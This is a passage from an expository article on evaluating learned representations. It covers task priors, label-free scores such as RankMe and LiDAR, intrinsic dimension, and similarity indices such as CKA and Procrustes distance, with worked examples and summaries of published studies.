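where $c$ depends only on the labels. A higher score means a lower loss. There are two limits to this result. It concerns the inputs used for fitting, not new ones, and once a representation has enough independent coordinates to fit any labelling, $VV^\top$ is the same for every such representation. The experiments use centred cosine similarity instead, for which the equation does not hold exactly.

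The prior comes from a second kernel matrix, $K$, which expresses a belief about which inputs are likely to share a label. It assigns each graph the probability

$$\mu(G)\;\propto\;e^{\mathrm{Tr}(KG)/T}.$$

Physicists call this a Gibbs distribution, and $T$ is its temperature. Graphs that join inputs with high similarity under $K$ are more probable, and a higher temperature weakens the preference. Because $\mathrm{Tr}(KG)$ is a sum over pairs, the exponential is a product over pairs, and each entry of $G$ is an independent coin flip with

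$$P(G_{ij}=1)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{K_{ij}}{T}\right)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-K_{ij}/T}}.$$

The mean and variance of the score follow directly:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Tr}(MG)]=\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{K_{ij}}{T}\right),$$

$$\mathrm{Var}[\mathrm{Tr}(MG)]=\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}^2\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{K_{ij}}{T}\right)\left[1-\sigma\!\left(\frac{K_{ij}}{T}\right)\right].$$

The mean estimates how well the representation does over the whole distribution of tasks, and the variance estimates how much its performance varies between tasks. Computing both takes about $n^2$ operations and doesn't require probes.

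### Four photographs

Suppose the inputs are (1) a dog on grass, (2) a dog on sand, (3) a cat on grass and (4) a cat on sand. Representation A groups them by animal, 12 and 34, and representation B groups them by ground, 13 and 24. Each kernel has $+1$ within a group and $-1$ across groups:

$$M_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1&-1\\-1&1&-1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\-1&1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

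Use A as the prior, $K=M_A$, with $T=1$. Two photographs share a label with probability $\sigma(1)=0.731$ if they show the same animal and $\sigma(-1)=0.269$ if they don't. A has eight entries of $+1$, all with probability 0.731, and eight of $-1$, all with probability 0.269, so its expected score is

$$8(0.731)-8(0.269)=3.70.$$

Half of B's entries of $+1$ have probability 0.731 and half have 0.269, and the same is true of its entries of $-1$. Its expected score is therefore

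$$4(0.731)+4(0.269)-4(0.731)-4(0.269)=0.$$

When B is the prior, the ranking reverses, with B scoring 3.70 and A scoring 0. The variance is $16\times0.731\times0.269=3.15$ in all four cases because every squared entry is 1, so it does not help in choosing between A and B.

As the temperature rises, every probability approaches one half. A's score under its own prior falls from 3.70 at $T=1$ to 0.40 at $T=10$ and tends to 0, which is already B's score. The limit is 0 for any centred kernel because its entries add up to zero. A prior that makes all graphs equally likely therefore gives every representation the same expected score.

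The independent coin flips also produce graphs that no task could have. For example, a graph may join input 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 but not 1 to 3. Of the $2^{16}=65{,}536$ possible tables for four inputs, only 15 correspond to a labelling. Patel and Balestriero therefore define a second distribution that allows only real labellings. Calculating with it exactly is infeasible for thousands of inputs, so they sample from it approximately by labelling the inputs one by one, favouring the class whose members each new input most resembles.

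Four photographs with at most two labels can be grouped in only eight ways, so we can calculate the expected scores exactly. A's prior at $T=1$ puts 98.9% of the probability on "dog or cat". A's expected score is then 7.93 and B's is 0.02. A still scores higher than B, but the earlier figure of 3.70 was not A's average over real tasks.

### The prior decides the winner

The biologist needs to know the ground, so she should choose B, but an evaluation with A as the prior would steer her away from it. The main experiment by Patel and Balestriero has the same weakness. They scored a range of public image networks on 8,192 photographs, using a prior kernel from EfficientNet-B5, a convolutional network. EfficientNet models ranked first, ahead of newer vision transformers.

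Their appendix gives a reason to doubt this ranking. When they repeated the calculation with other networks as the prior, a network's mean score was generally higher if the prior came from that same network. The variance showed no such pattern. EfficientNet's first place may therefore reflect its similarity to the prior more than its quality.

Patel and Balestriero also checked the scores against real linear probes, which they fitted on 33 networks using two-class tasks sampled from the EfficientNet prior. Networks with a higher mean score tended to have higher average accuracy, and stronger networks varied less from task to task. They plot the correlations and say the agreement is not exact. Since the sampled tasks came from the same prior as the scores, the check supports using the formulas instead of fitting probes, but it doesn't support the choice of prior. A stricter test would compare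 the scores with accuracy on tasks that people chose independently, such as those in VTAB.

A suite of tasks also has a prior, but it can go unstated. This method makes its prior explicit, so a critic can substitute another and recompute everything in minutes. For example, multiplying two priors amounts to adding their kernels. With $K=M_A+M_B$ and $T=1$, A and B both score 3.05, while a third representation that groups the dog on grass with the cat on sand, which is the XOR of animal and ground, scores 0. A designer can also build the prior from augmentations, by joining only altered copies of the same picture. This avoids favouring one network but favours invariance to those augmentations, with the drawbacks that Xiao and colleagues measured for rotation.

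There seems to be no direct follow-up yet, though other work has used explicit task distributions for different purposes. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) assumes that a future task is a weighted sum of a network's features plus noise, with weights that are equally likely to point in any direction. This assumption gives no probability to tasks that depend on information the features have lost. It also depends on how the features are scaled, because multiplying one feature by ten makes it contribute a hundred times as much variance to the average task.

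In *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*, Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026) compare 11 priors, here meaning generators of training tasks for models of tabular data. They trained the same small network on tasks from each prior and tested it on 16 real datasets. One prior had the best average score and the most first places, another had the best average rank, and the two differed little. Priors whose tasks looked statistically similar did not always produce similar results, so resemblance to real data is an imperfect guide to choosing a prior.

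### Separate claims about smell

A single average over a suite or distribution of tasks combines different things one might want to know about a representation. Huang and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Accuracy*, assessed them separately when they audited representations of molecules as models of human smell. They compared two general-purpose networks trained on the written formulas of molecules, MoLFormer and ChemBERTa, with two conventional chemical descriptions, RDKit descriptors and Morgan fingerprints.

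The researchers first tested whether the human ratings were consistent enough to serve as a target. People had rated smells for intensity, pleasantness and familiarity, and these ratings give a distance between any two molecules. The researchers split the raters randomly into halves and computed the rank correlation between the two halves' distances. The median was 0.743 in a dataset of 476 molecules and 0.855 in another of 73. The ratings were fairly reliable, so noise is unlikely to explain much of a representation's failure to match them.

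| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Do distances in the representation match distances in the ratings? | Correlations of 0.019 to 0.158, with no consistent lead for the learned networks |
| Added prediction | Does MoLFormer reduce the error of a predictor that already has both chemical descriptions? | Error went from 13.369 to 13.368 in one dataset and from 9.734 to 10.111 in the other |
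| Replication | Do the two datasets agree about the 63 molecules they share? | Correlation of 0.331 |
| Transfer | Does a learned network help to predict ratings of mixtures whose components are all new? | Two of four changes in error were sizeable improvements, but every interval included zero |

How much MoLFormer appears to improve prediction depends on the baseline. When the predictor started with only the RDKit descriptors, adding MoLFormer appeared to reduce the error slightly in both datasets, though with wide uncertainty. The apparent gain vanished when the predictor also had the Morgan fingerprints. If a benchmark compared MoLFormer with RDKit alone, readers could credit the network with information that a standard fingerprint already supplies.

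A probe can also predict well from a representation whose distances match poorly, because it needs only one useful direction, while the distances depend on everything in the representation. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports that, within one family of models, probes predict the chosen factors better from larger encoders, even though those factors account for a smaller share of the encoders' variance. So the molecular networks may still contain information about smell despite their weak match with the human distances.

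The replication test shows that disagreement between the two datasets limits how well any representation could match both. A representation that reproduced the first dataset's distances perfectly would still have a correlation of only 0.331 with the second's on the shared molecules. The datasets differ in raters and procedures, and Huang and Sun do not claim to know which differences matter.

The evidence is weakest for transfer, which was tested on only 20 mixtures because 101 of the 222 had to be discarded to keep training and test components completely separate. MoLFormer had its larger effect on intensity and ChemBERTa on pleasantness, but with so few mixtures either result could be chance. The audit covers only three ratings per smell. It also includes only general-purpose networks, so a network trained specifically on smell might do better on any of the four tests.

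## Can quality be measured without choosing a task?

Task suites, loss-data curves and task priors all require labels or a stated belief about them. A developer with fifty versions of a network, all trained on unlabelled pictures, may have neither and still need to decide which version to keep. Several scores are meant to rank the versions from their representations alone. They measure the shape of the cloud of points formed by a dataset's vectors. Their formulas don't include a task, but each score still favours some tasks over others.

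### How many directions are in use?

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed counting the directions along which the cloud extends. Let $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ be the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the vectors. They measure the cloud's extent along a set of perpendicular directions. Apart from a tiny constant for numerical stability, the score is

$$\mathrm{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

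Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates, one for the animal and one for the ground. If the cloud extends equally far along both, each $p_k$ is one half and the score is 2. If it extends three times as far along the animal coordinate, the values are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is 1.75. If it doesn't extend along the ground coordinate at all, the score is 1.

The main theoretical support for measuring quality by rank is Cover's theorem. If we label a set of points at random, a linear probe is more likely to separate the labels when the points span more dimensions. Using this to judge quality assumes that all labellings matter equally, but real tasks are not random labellings, and many need few directions. Garrido and colleagues show that the benefit of higher rank for classification levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes. This fits the bird networks that Sevetlidis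 compared, which had only two classes to separate and were about equally accurate despite very different effective ranks.

RankMe also doesn't measure whether a direction is useful. If camera noise of the same extent replaced the ground coordinate, the score would stay at 1.75. Garrido and colleagues therefore describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

The RankMe paper tested its rank-based score on 110 networks from five self-supervised methods and on 11 datasets. Choosing training settings by RankMe instead of by labelled ImageNet accuracy lowered average performance by less than half a percentage point. The paper recommends using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method, because rank is not the only thing that affects performance.

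### Using altered copies to identify noise

Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, tried to count only the informative directions. Their score applies to networks that learn by matching altered copies or parts of the same picture. For each picture $x$, let $\mu_x$ be the average vector of its altered copies. The matrix $\Sigma_b$ is the covariance of these averages across pictures, and $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the copies around their own averages, plus a small constant on the diagonal. LiDAR applies the entropy formula above to the eigenvalues of

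$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}.$$

Suppose that along the first coordinate the averages have variance 1 and the copies vary around them with variance 0.01, and that these variances are reversed along the second. Each coordinate then has a total variance of 1.01, so RankMe, computed on the copies, is 2. LiDAR's eigenvalues are 100 and 0.01, so its score is about 1.001, which in effect counts only the first coordinate.

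This is an improvement if the second coordinate is noise. But if the alterations change colour and the second coordinate records colour, LiDAR leaves out information that someone may need. Using the score means assuming that no task depends on what the alterations change. Xiao and colleagues measured the same weakness in training with rotated pictures.

Thilak and colleagues varied the training settings of I-JEPA, a method that predicts the representations of hidden parts of a picture. They ranked the resulting networks by RankMe and by LiDAR, then compared each ranking with the ranking by linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. The Kendall correlation was 0.58 for RankMe and 0.82 for LiDAR. Computing RankMe on altered pictures raised its correlation to 0.75, so most of LiDAR's advantage came from using altered pictures. With 20 randomly chosen combinations of settings, this version of RankMe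 had a higher correlation than LiDAR.

A measure can rank networks well overall without ranking the best one first. In that random search, the best network reached 69.0% accuracy. The network RankMe ranked highest reached 53.4%, and the one LiDAR ranked highest reached 61.2% or 66.9%, depending on which of I-JEPA's two encoders supplied the vectors.

RankMe can also be misleading within a single training run. During I-JEPA training, the rank rose early and then fell quickly, and probe accuracy was highest far from the rank's peak. LiDAR rose more steadily, along with accuracy. However, Thilak and colleagues found cases with another method, VICReg, where LiDAR was negatively correlated with accuracy. They compared only networks trained with the same method, because different methods alter pictures in different ways.

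### Dimensions of a curved surface

Points on a circle extend equally in two directions, so RankMe gives them a score of 2. But their intrinsic dimension is 1, because a single number, the angle, is enough to locate any of them.

A common way to estimate it uses each point's two nearest neighbours. Let $r_1(i)$ and $r_2(i)$ be the distances from point $i$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let $\mu_i=r_2(i)/r_1(i)$. If the points have roughly constant density over such short distances on a surface of dimension $D$, the ratio follows the distribution $D\mu^{-(D+1)}$ for $\mu\ge1$. Maximising the likelihood over $N$ points gives

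$$\hat D=\frac{N}{\sum_i\ln\mu_i}.$$

An average logarithm of 0.5 gives an estimate of 2, and an average of 0.05 gives 20. When there are many dimensions, the second neighbour is usually only slightly further away than the first.

Earlier research associated a low intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer with better test accuracy. Someone who prefers low values assumes their tasks depend on the few factors the representation still varies with. For the biologist, a low value would be a bad sign if the network had reached it by discarding information about the ground.

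The circle shows that a representation can do well on both RankMe, which favours more dimensions, and this score, which favours fewer. The ideal representation that Dubois and colleagues described also does well on both, since it gives interchangeable inputs identical vectors but spans many dimensions.

### A test on 260 image networks

Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, computed seven such scores for 260 public image networks and compared them with the accuracy of linear and nearest-neighbour probes on six datasets. The table gives rank correlations for two of the scores, and the asterisk marks the only correlation that is not statistically significant.

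| Dataset | RankMe, linear | RankMe, neighbour | Intrinsic dimension, linear | Intrinsic dimension, neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.24 | 0.34 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 0.22 | 0.37 | −0.63 | −0.67 |
| Food | 0.38 | 0.47 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Flowers | 0.09* | 0.31 | −0.76 | −0.69 |
| Scenes (Places-365) | 0.46 | 0.54 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.42 | 0.56 | −0.21 | −0.25 |

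Intrinsic dimension was the only one of the seven scores to correlate significantly with linear-probe performance on all six datasets, and Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that it is the most reliable of them. But RankMe's correlation was significant on every dataset except flowers, and it was stronger than intrinsic dimension's on scenes and satellite images. With the nearest-neighbour probe, RankMe was also significant on all six datasets, as were two scores that measure how evenly the points spread out. A correlation of −0.6 accounts for about 36% of the variation in the networks' ranks, but one of −0.2 accounts for only about 4%, so intrinsic dimension is of little use for choosing a network on scenes and satellite images.

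Another score, the condition number, seems to have predicted the behaviour of the probe. This score is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. Its correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 0.33 for the linear probe but 0.04 for the nearest-neighbour probe. Arputharaj and colleagues attribute the first figure to their linear probe's fitting method, which is numerically sensitive to the condition number.

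The results also change within a single architecture family. On CIFAR-100, RankMe's correlation was 0.24 across all the networks but between 0.60 and 0.90 within each of four families. It was significant in 23 of the 24 combinations of family and dataset. Intrinsic dimension was less reliable within families, with no significant correlation for ResNets on four of the six datasets.

RankMe's success within families may partly reflect network size. Larger networks in a family often produce longer vectors and are also more accurate. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the length of the vector, its correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-100 for the RegNet family fell from 0.90 to −0.54. In a related check on the whole collection, intrinsic dimension still predicted accuracy on every dataset except scenes after they corrected for the number of weights.

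The results also depended on how the networks were trained. Intrinsic dimension was significant on five of the six datasets for the 32 self-supervised networks, but on only three for the 209 networks trained with labels. For the self-supervised networks, RankMe, which Garrido and colleagues designed for self-supervised learning, was significant only on scenes and satellite images. This does not contradict the earlier results, because Garrido and colleagues compared runs of one method and applied RankMe to the output of a projector, extra layers that developers discard after training. Public networks usually come without a projector, so the 2026 study applied RankMe to the representation itself.

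### Which layer of a language model?

Choosing a layer is a narrower problem, because all the candidates come from one network. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, fitted probes at every layer of 25 text models on 13 datasets. The best layer depended on the task and on how they combined the token vectors. When they averaged the vectors of all tokens, the best layer came early in 61% of runs. When they used a special token meant to summarise the text, it came late in 67%.

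They then tried to find the best layer without labels, using an index that adds four terms. The first is higher when a power law fits the singular values badly, the second when effective rank is high, and the third when the condition number is low and the intrinsic dimension is high. The fourth is higher for layers about four-fifths of the way through the model.

The main test covered 383 combinations of encoder model, dataset and set-up. Encoders are models that read a whole text at once, such as BERT. Always picking the best layer would have improved on the last layer by an average of 3.00 percentage points. Choosing the layer by the index gained 1.20 points, choosing by effective rank alone gained 0.45, and choosing by intrinsic dimension lost 0.90.

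The index gives higher scores to representations with high intrinsic dimension, but across image networks, low intrinsic dimension was associated with higher accuracy. The two studies use different types of data, and one compares layers while the other compares whole networks, so both findings may be correct. But a developer can't assume that a higher score means a better representation in a new setting.

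The index also depends partly on labels, because its preference for late-middle layers comes from earlier probing studies. Without that preference, the gain falls to 0.73 points. On four decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right, the gain was only 0.11 points. Batra and colleagues tested these models only on multiple-choice questions, where the last layer was already close to the best, so the result is weak evidence about decoders on other tasks.

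### Four properties of a chosen factor

Another approach replaces the downstream task with a simple factor that researchers can control. Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, measured four properties for factors such as hue, brightness and speech rate:

- Informativeness is how accurately a probe predicts the factor.
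- Equivariance means that changing the factor in the input has a predictable effect on the representation. One test predicts the size of the change from the representations before and after it. Another predicts the new representation from the old one and the size of the change.
- Invariance is the cosine similarity between the representations before and after a change.
- Disentanglement is how little a probe's error for one factor grows when another factor changes.

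The last test is weaker than the strict definition of disentanglement, because an unpenalised linear probe cannot detect a rotation that mixes the coordinates.

Plachouras and colleagues conclude that models with similar downstream performance can differ substantially on these measures. In their closest example, the speech models Whisper and HuBERT ranked first and second at predicting speech rate, but Whisper's representation was robust to reverberation while HuBERT's was more sensitive to it. The match is only approximate because the two models were not exactly equal on speech rate. A ranking by speech rate still wouldn't reveal this difference in sensitivity, which matters to a developer working with recordings made in echoing rooms.

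The properties can also conflict. Speech models that predicted speech rate better tended to do worse on the second equivariance test, in which a probe predicts how a change moves the representation. Plachouras and colleagues offer the untested explanation that a representation may form tight clusters by speech rate, which helps prediction but makes movement between clusters less smooth.

These measurements are more informative than a single score for the whole cloud because someone has chosen which factors to measure, and that amounts to choosing a task, although a very simple one. SimCLR, a contrastive method that randomly alters hue and saturation during training, did well at predicting brightness but poorly at predicting hue and saturation. A developer could use this result to predict trouble on a task that depends on hue.

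### Similar to what?

If one network is known to be good, we could judge another by how similar its representation is. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the two networks' kernel matrices. If $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the centred matrices for the same inputs, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_AK_B)}{\|K_A\|_F\,\|K_B\|_F},$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the matrices are the same up to scale.

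In the discussion of task priors, one representation grouped the four photographs by animal and the other by ground. The products of their matrix entries cancel, so their CKA is 0, even though each is perfect for its own task. A third representation with a CKA of 1 to the animal representation would be useless to the biologist. Patel and Balestriero's score for a task has the same numerator as CKA, with the graph of shared labels in place of $K_B$. Choosing a reference network is therefore much like choosing a task.

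Procrustes distance compares the vectors more directly. Put the vectors of each representation in the columns of matrices $A$ and $B$, centre them, and scale each matrix so that its squared entries add up to 1. The squared distance is what remains after the best rotation or reflection $Q$:

$$d^2(A,B)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|B-QA\|_F^2.$$

The two measures can disagree about what counts as a large change. Take the representation whose extent is 3 along the animal coordinate and 1 along the ground coordinate, and delete the ground. CKA depends on the fourth powers of the extents, and the similarity to the original is

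$$\frac{3^4}{\sqrt{3^4+1^4}\,\sqrt{3^4}}\approx0.994.$$

The squared Procrustes distance is about 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 2. Losing everything the biologist needs barely changes CKA but affects Procrustes distance more.

CKA can also be high for unrelated representations. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that it is sensitive to the ratio of features to samples. For two representations made of independent random noise, with $k$ coordinates and $n$ inputs, linear CKA is roughly $k/(k+n)$. This is about 0.87 for a ResNet-50's 2,048 coordinates and the biologist's three hundred pictures, and would fall to about 0.06 with 30,000 pictures.

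### Does the index notice a change in behaviour?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) that a good similarity index should respond to changes that alter a network's behaviour and ignore those that do not. They tested CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA, which finds the most strongly correlated directions in two representations and ignores differences in scale.

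They first deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, starting with those along which the data varied least. As a baseline, they used the distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. CKA distance exceeded this baseline only after they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, a probe's accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance exceeded its baseline after about 85% of the directions were deleted, when accuracy was 70%. PWCCA distance exceeded its baseline after 55%, when accuracy was 75%, but it rated the same layer of two differently seeded networks as further apart than any two layers they compared within one network.

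Ding and colleagues then measured how well each distance predicts differences in behaviour. They used the most accurate network in each set as the reference, and calculated the rank correlation between a network's distance from the reference and its shortfall in accuracy.

| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed | Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
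| Deleted directions and seed | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The third row is the most interesting for finding failures because distances between representations of ordinary sentences partly predicted accuracy on misleading ones. But choosing the reference required knowing accuracy on the misleading sentences, so a developer without those labels couldn't use the method. All three measures do poorly in the last two rows. Procrustes distance and CKA also failed to predict how well image networks would handle noise, blur and similar corruptions, in a test that did not include PWCCA.

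Later benchmarks cover more cases. *ReSi* (2024) tests indices by comparing them with differences in networks' predictions and by checking whether they separate groups of networks that researchers deliberately made different. It covers 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) used it to compare new indices with 24 existing ones and describes performance as "very task-dependent". An index that worked in one comparison therefore needs checking before it is used in another.

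### Ranking checkpoints and predicting failures

Label-free scores appear to rank versions of one network more reliably than they rank different networks. Among versions of I-JEPA, LiDAR's Kendall correlation with accuracy was 0.82 in the main search, while no score in the 260-network study had a consistently strong correlation across datasets. These results are not entirely comparable, because Thilak and colleagues tested mainly on ImageNet, which they had also used for training, and the larger study included more distant tasks. But RankMe also did much better within architecture families than across them, even if size explains part of that. Because label-free scores have failed with I-JEPA and VICReg, a developer should still check the highest-scoring versions with a few labels.

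Predicting failure on a particular task is harder. Suppose we shuffle the vectors of a good representation so that each picture gets another picture's vector. The set of vectors is the same, so RankMe and intrinsic dimension do not change. LiDAR doesn't change either, provided all the altered copies of a picture move together. But a picture's vector now has nothing to do with its content, so a probe trained on some of the pictures would do no better than guessing on the rest.

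The scores can correlate with accuracy only because no real network shuffles its vectors like this. The correlations depend on features shared by the networks in the study, such as how developers trained them, and may not hold for a network trained differently. A score is also the same whichever task the user has in mind. The representation that grouped the four photographs by animal and the one that grouped them by ground have identical singular values and the same set of distances between points. The biologist could tell them apart with just two labelled photographs, one of a dog on grass and one of a dog on sand.
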